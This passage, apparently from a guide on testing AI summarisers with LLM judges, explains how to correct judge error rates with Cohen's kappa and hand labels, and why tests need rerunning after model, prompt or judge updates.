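Their interval, which allows for chance in both samples, is about 48% to 71%. A Wilson interval on the judge's raw verdicts would be narrower, at 66% to 72%, but wouldn't contain the corrected rate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 hand-checked summaries, so checking more summaries by hand would narrow the interval far more than running the judge on another thousand.

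The judge and the person agree on 85 of the 100, but some of that agreement is luck. Given how often each says yes, they would agree 53.8% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.538) ÷ (1 − 0.538) = 0.68

The correction matters most when errors are rare. If 5 of 100 bylines are invented, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the person 95% of the time, and its kappa is 0. But kappa can be low even for good scorers when nearly every item has the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), human experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but their kappa was only 0.067. The tester should therefore publish all four counts beside the kappa.

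Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 randomly chosen hand labels for each version under comparison, and a kappa of at least 0.61. Those labels should not be used to tune the judge's prompt. The correction is still necessary when kappa is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false differences between systems about 37% of the time.

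### Repeating the test

A test result applies only to the version tested. Providers can change a hosted model without changing its name, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li point out in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). In their small trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected a silent update, though ordinary randomness could also explain it.

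The publisher should rerun the test after any change to the model, prompt, extractor or page template, and also on a schedule in case the provider has changed something. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, rates changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest change, and recommends testing each separately first.

Comparing totals can hide changes to individual items. If an update loses 12 licences and recovers 12 others, retention stays at 65%, although 24 of the 200 items have changed. *RADE* proposes reporting the share of items that changed, here 12%, and inspecting those items. The tester should first run the old version several times, because if two identical runs already differ on 10% of items, a 12% change is weak evidence that the update had an effect. The measure also misses changes within a category, such as one invented author replacing another.

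The judge also needs a new check. In a single case, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that gave opposite results in May and June 2026, with the same protocol and the same named version of GPT-4o as evaluator. Checking a new sample by hand would show whether the pipeline had changed or only its judge.

Chishti and colleagues recommend setting limits in advance and holding back any update that breaks them. For attribution, each field needs its own limit, and invented authors need a separate, much stricter one. Otherwise a gain in article links could offset a rise in false bylines.
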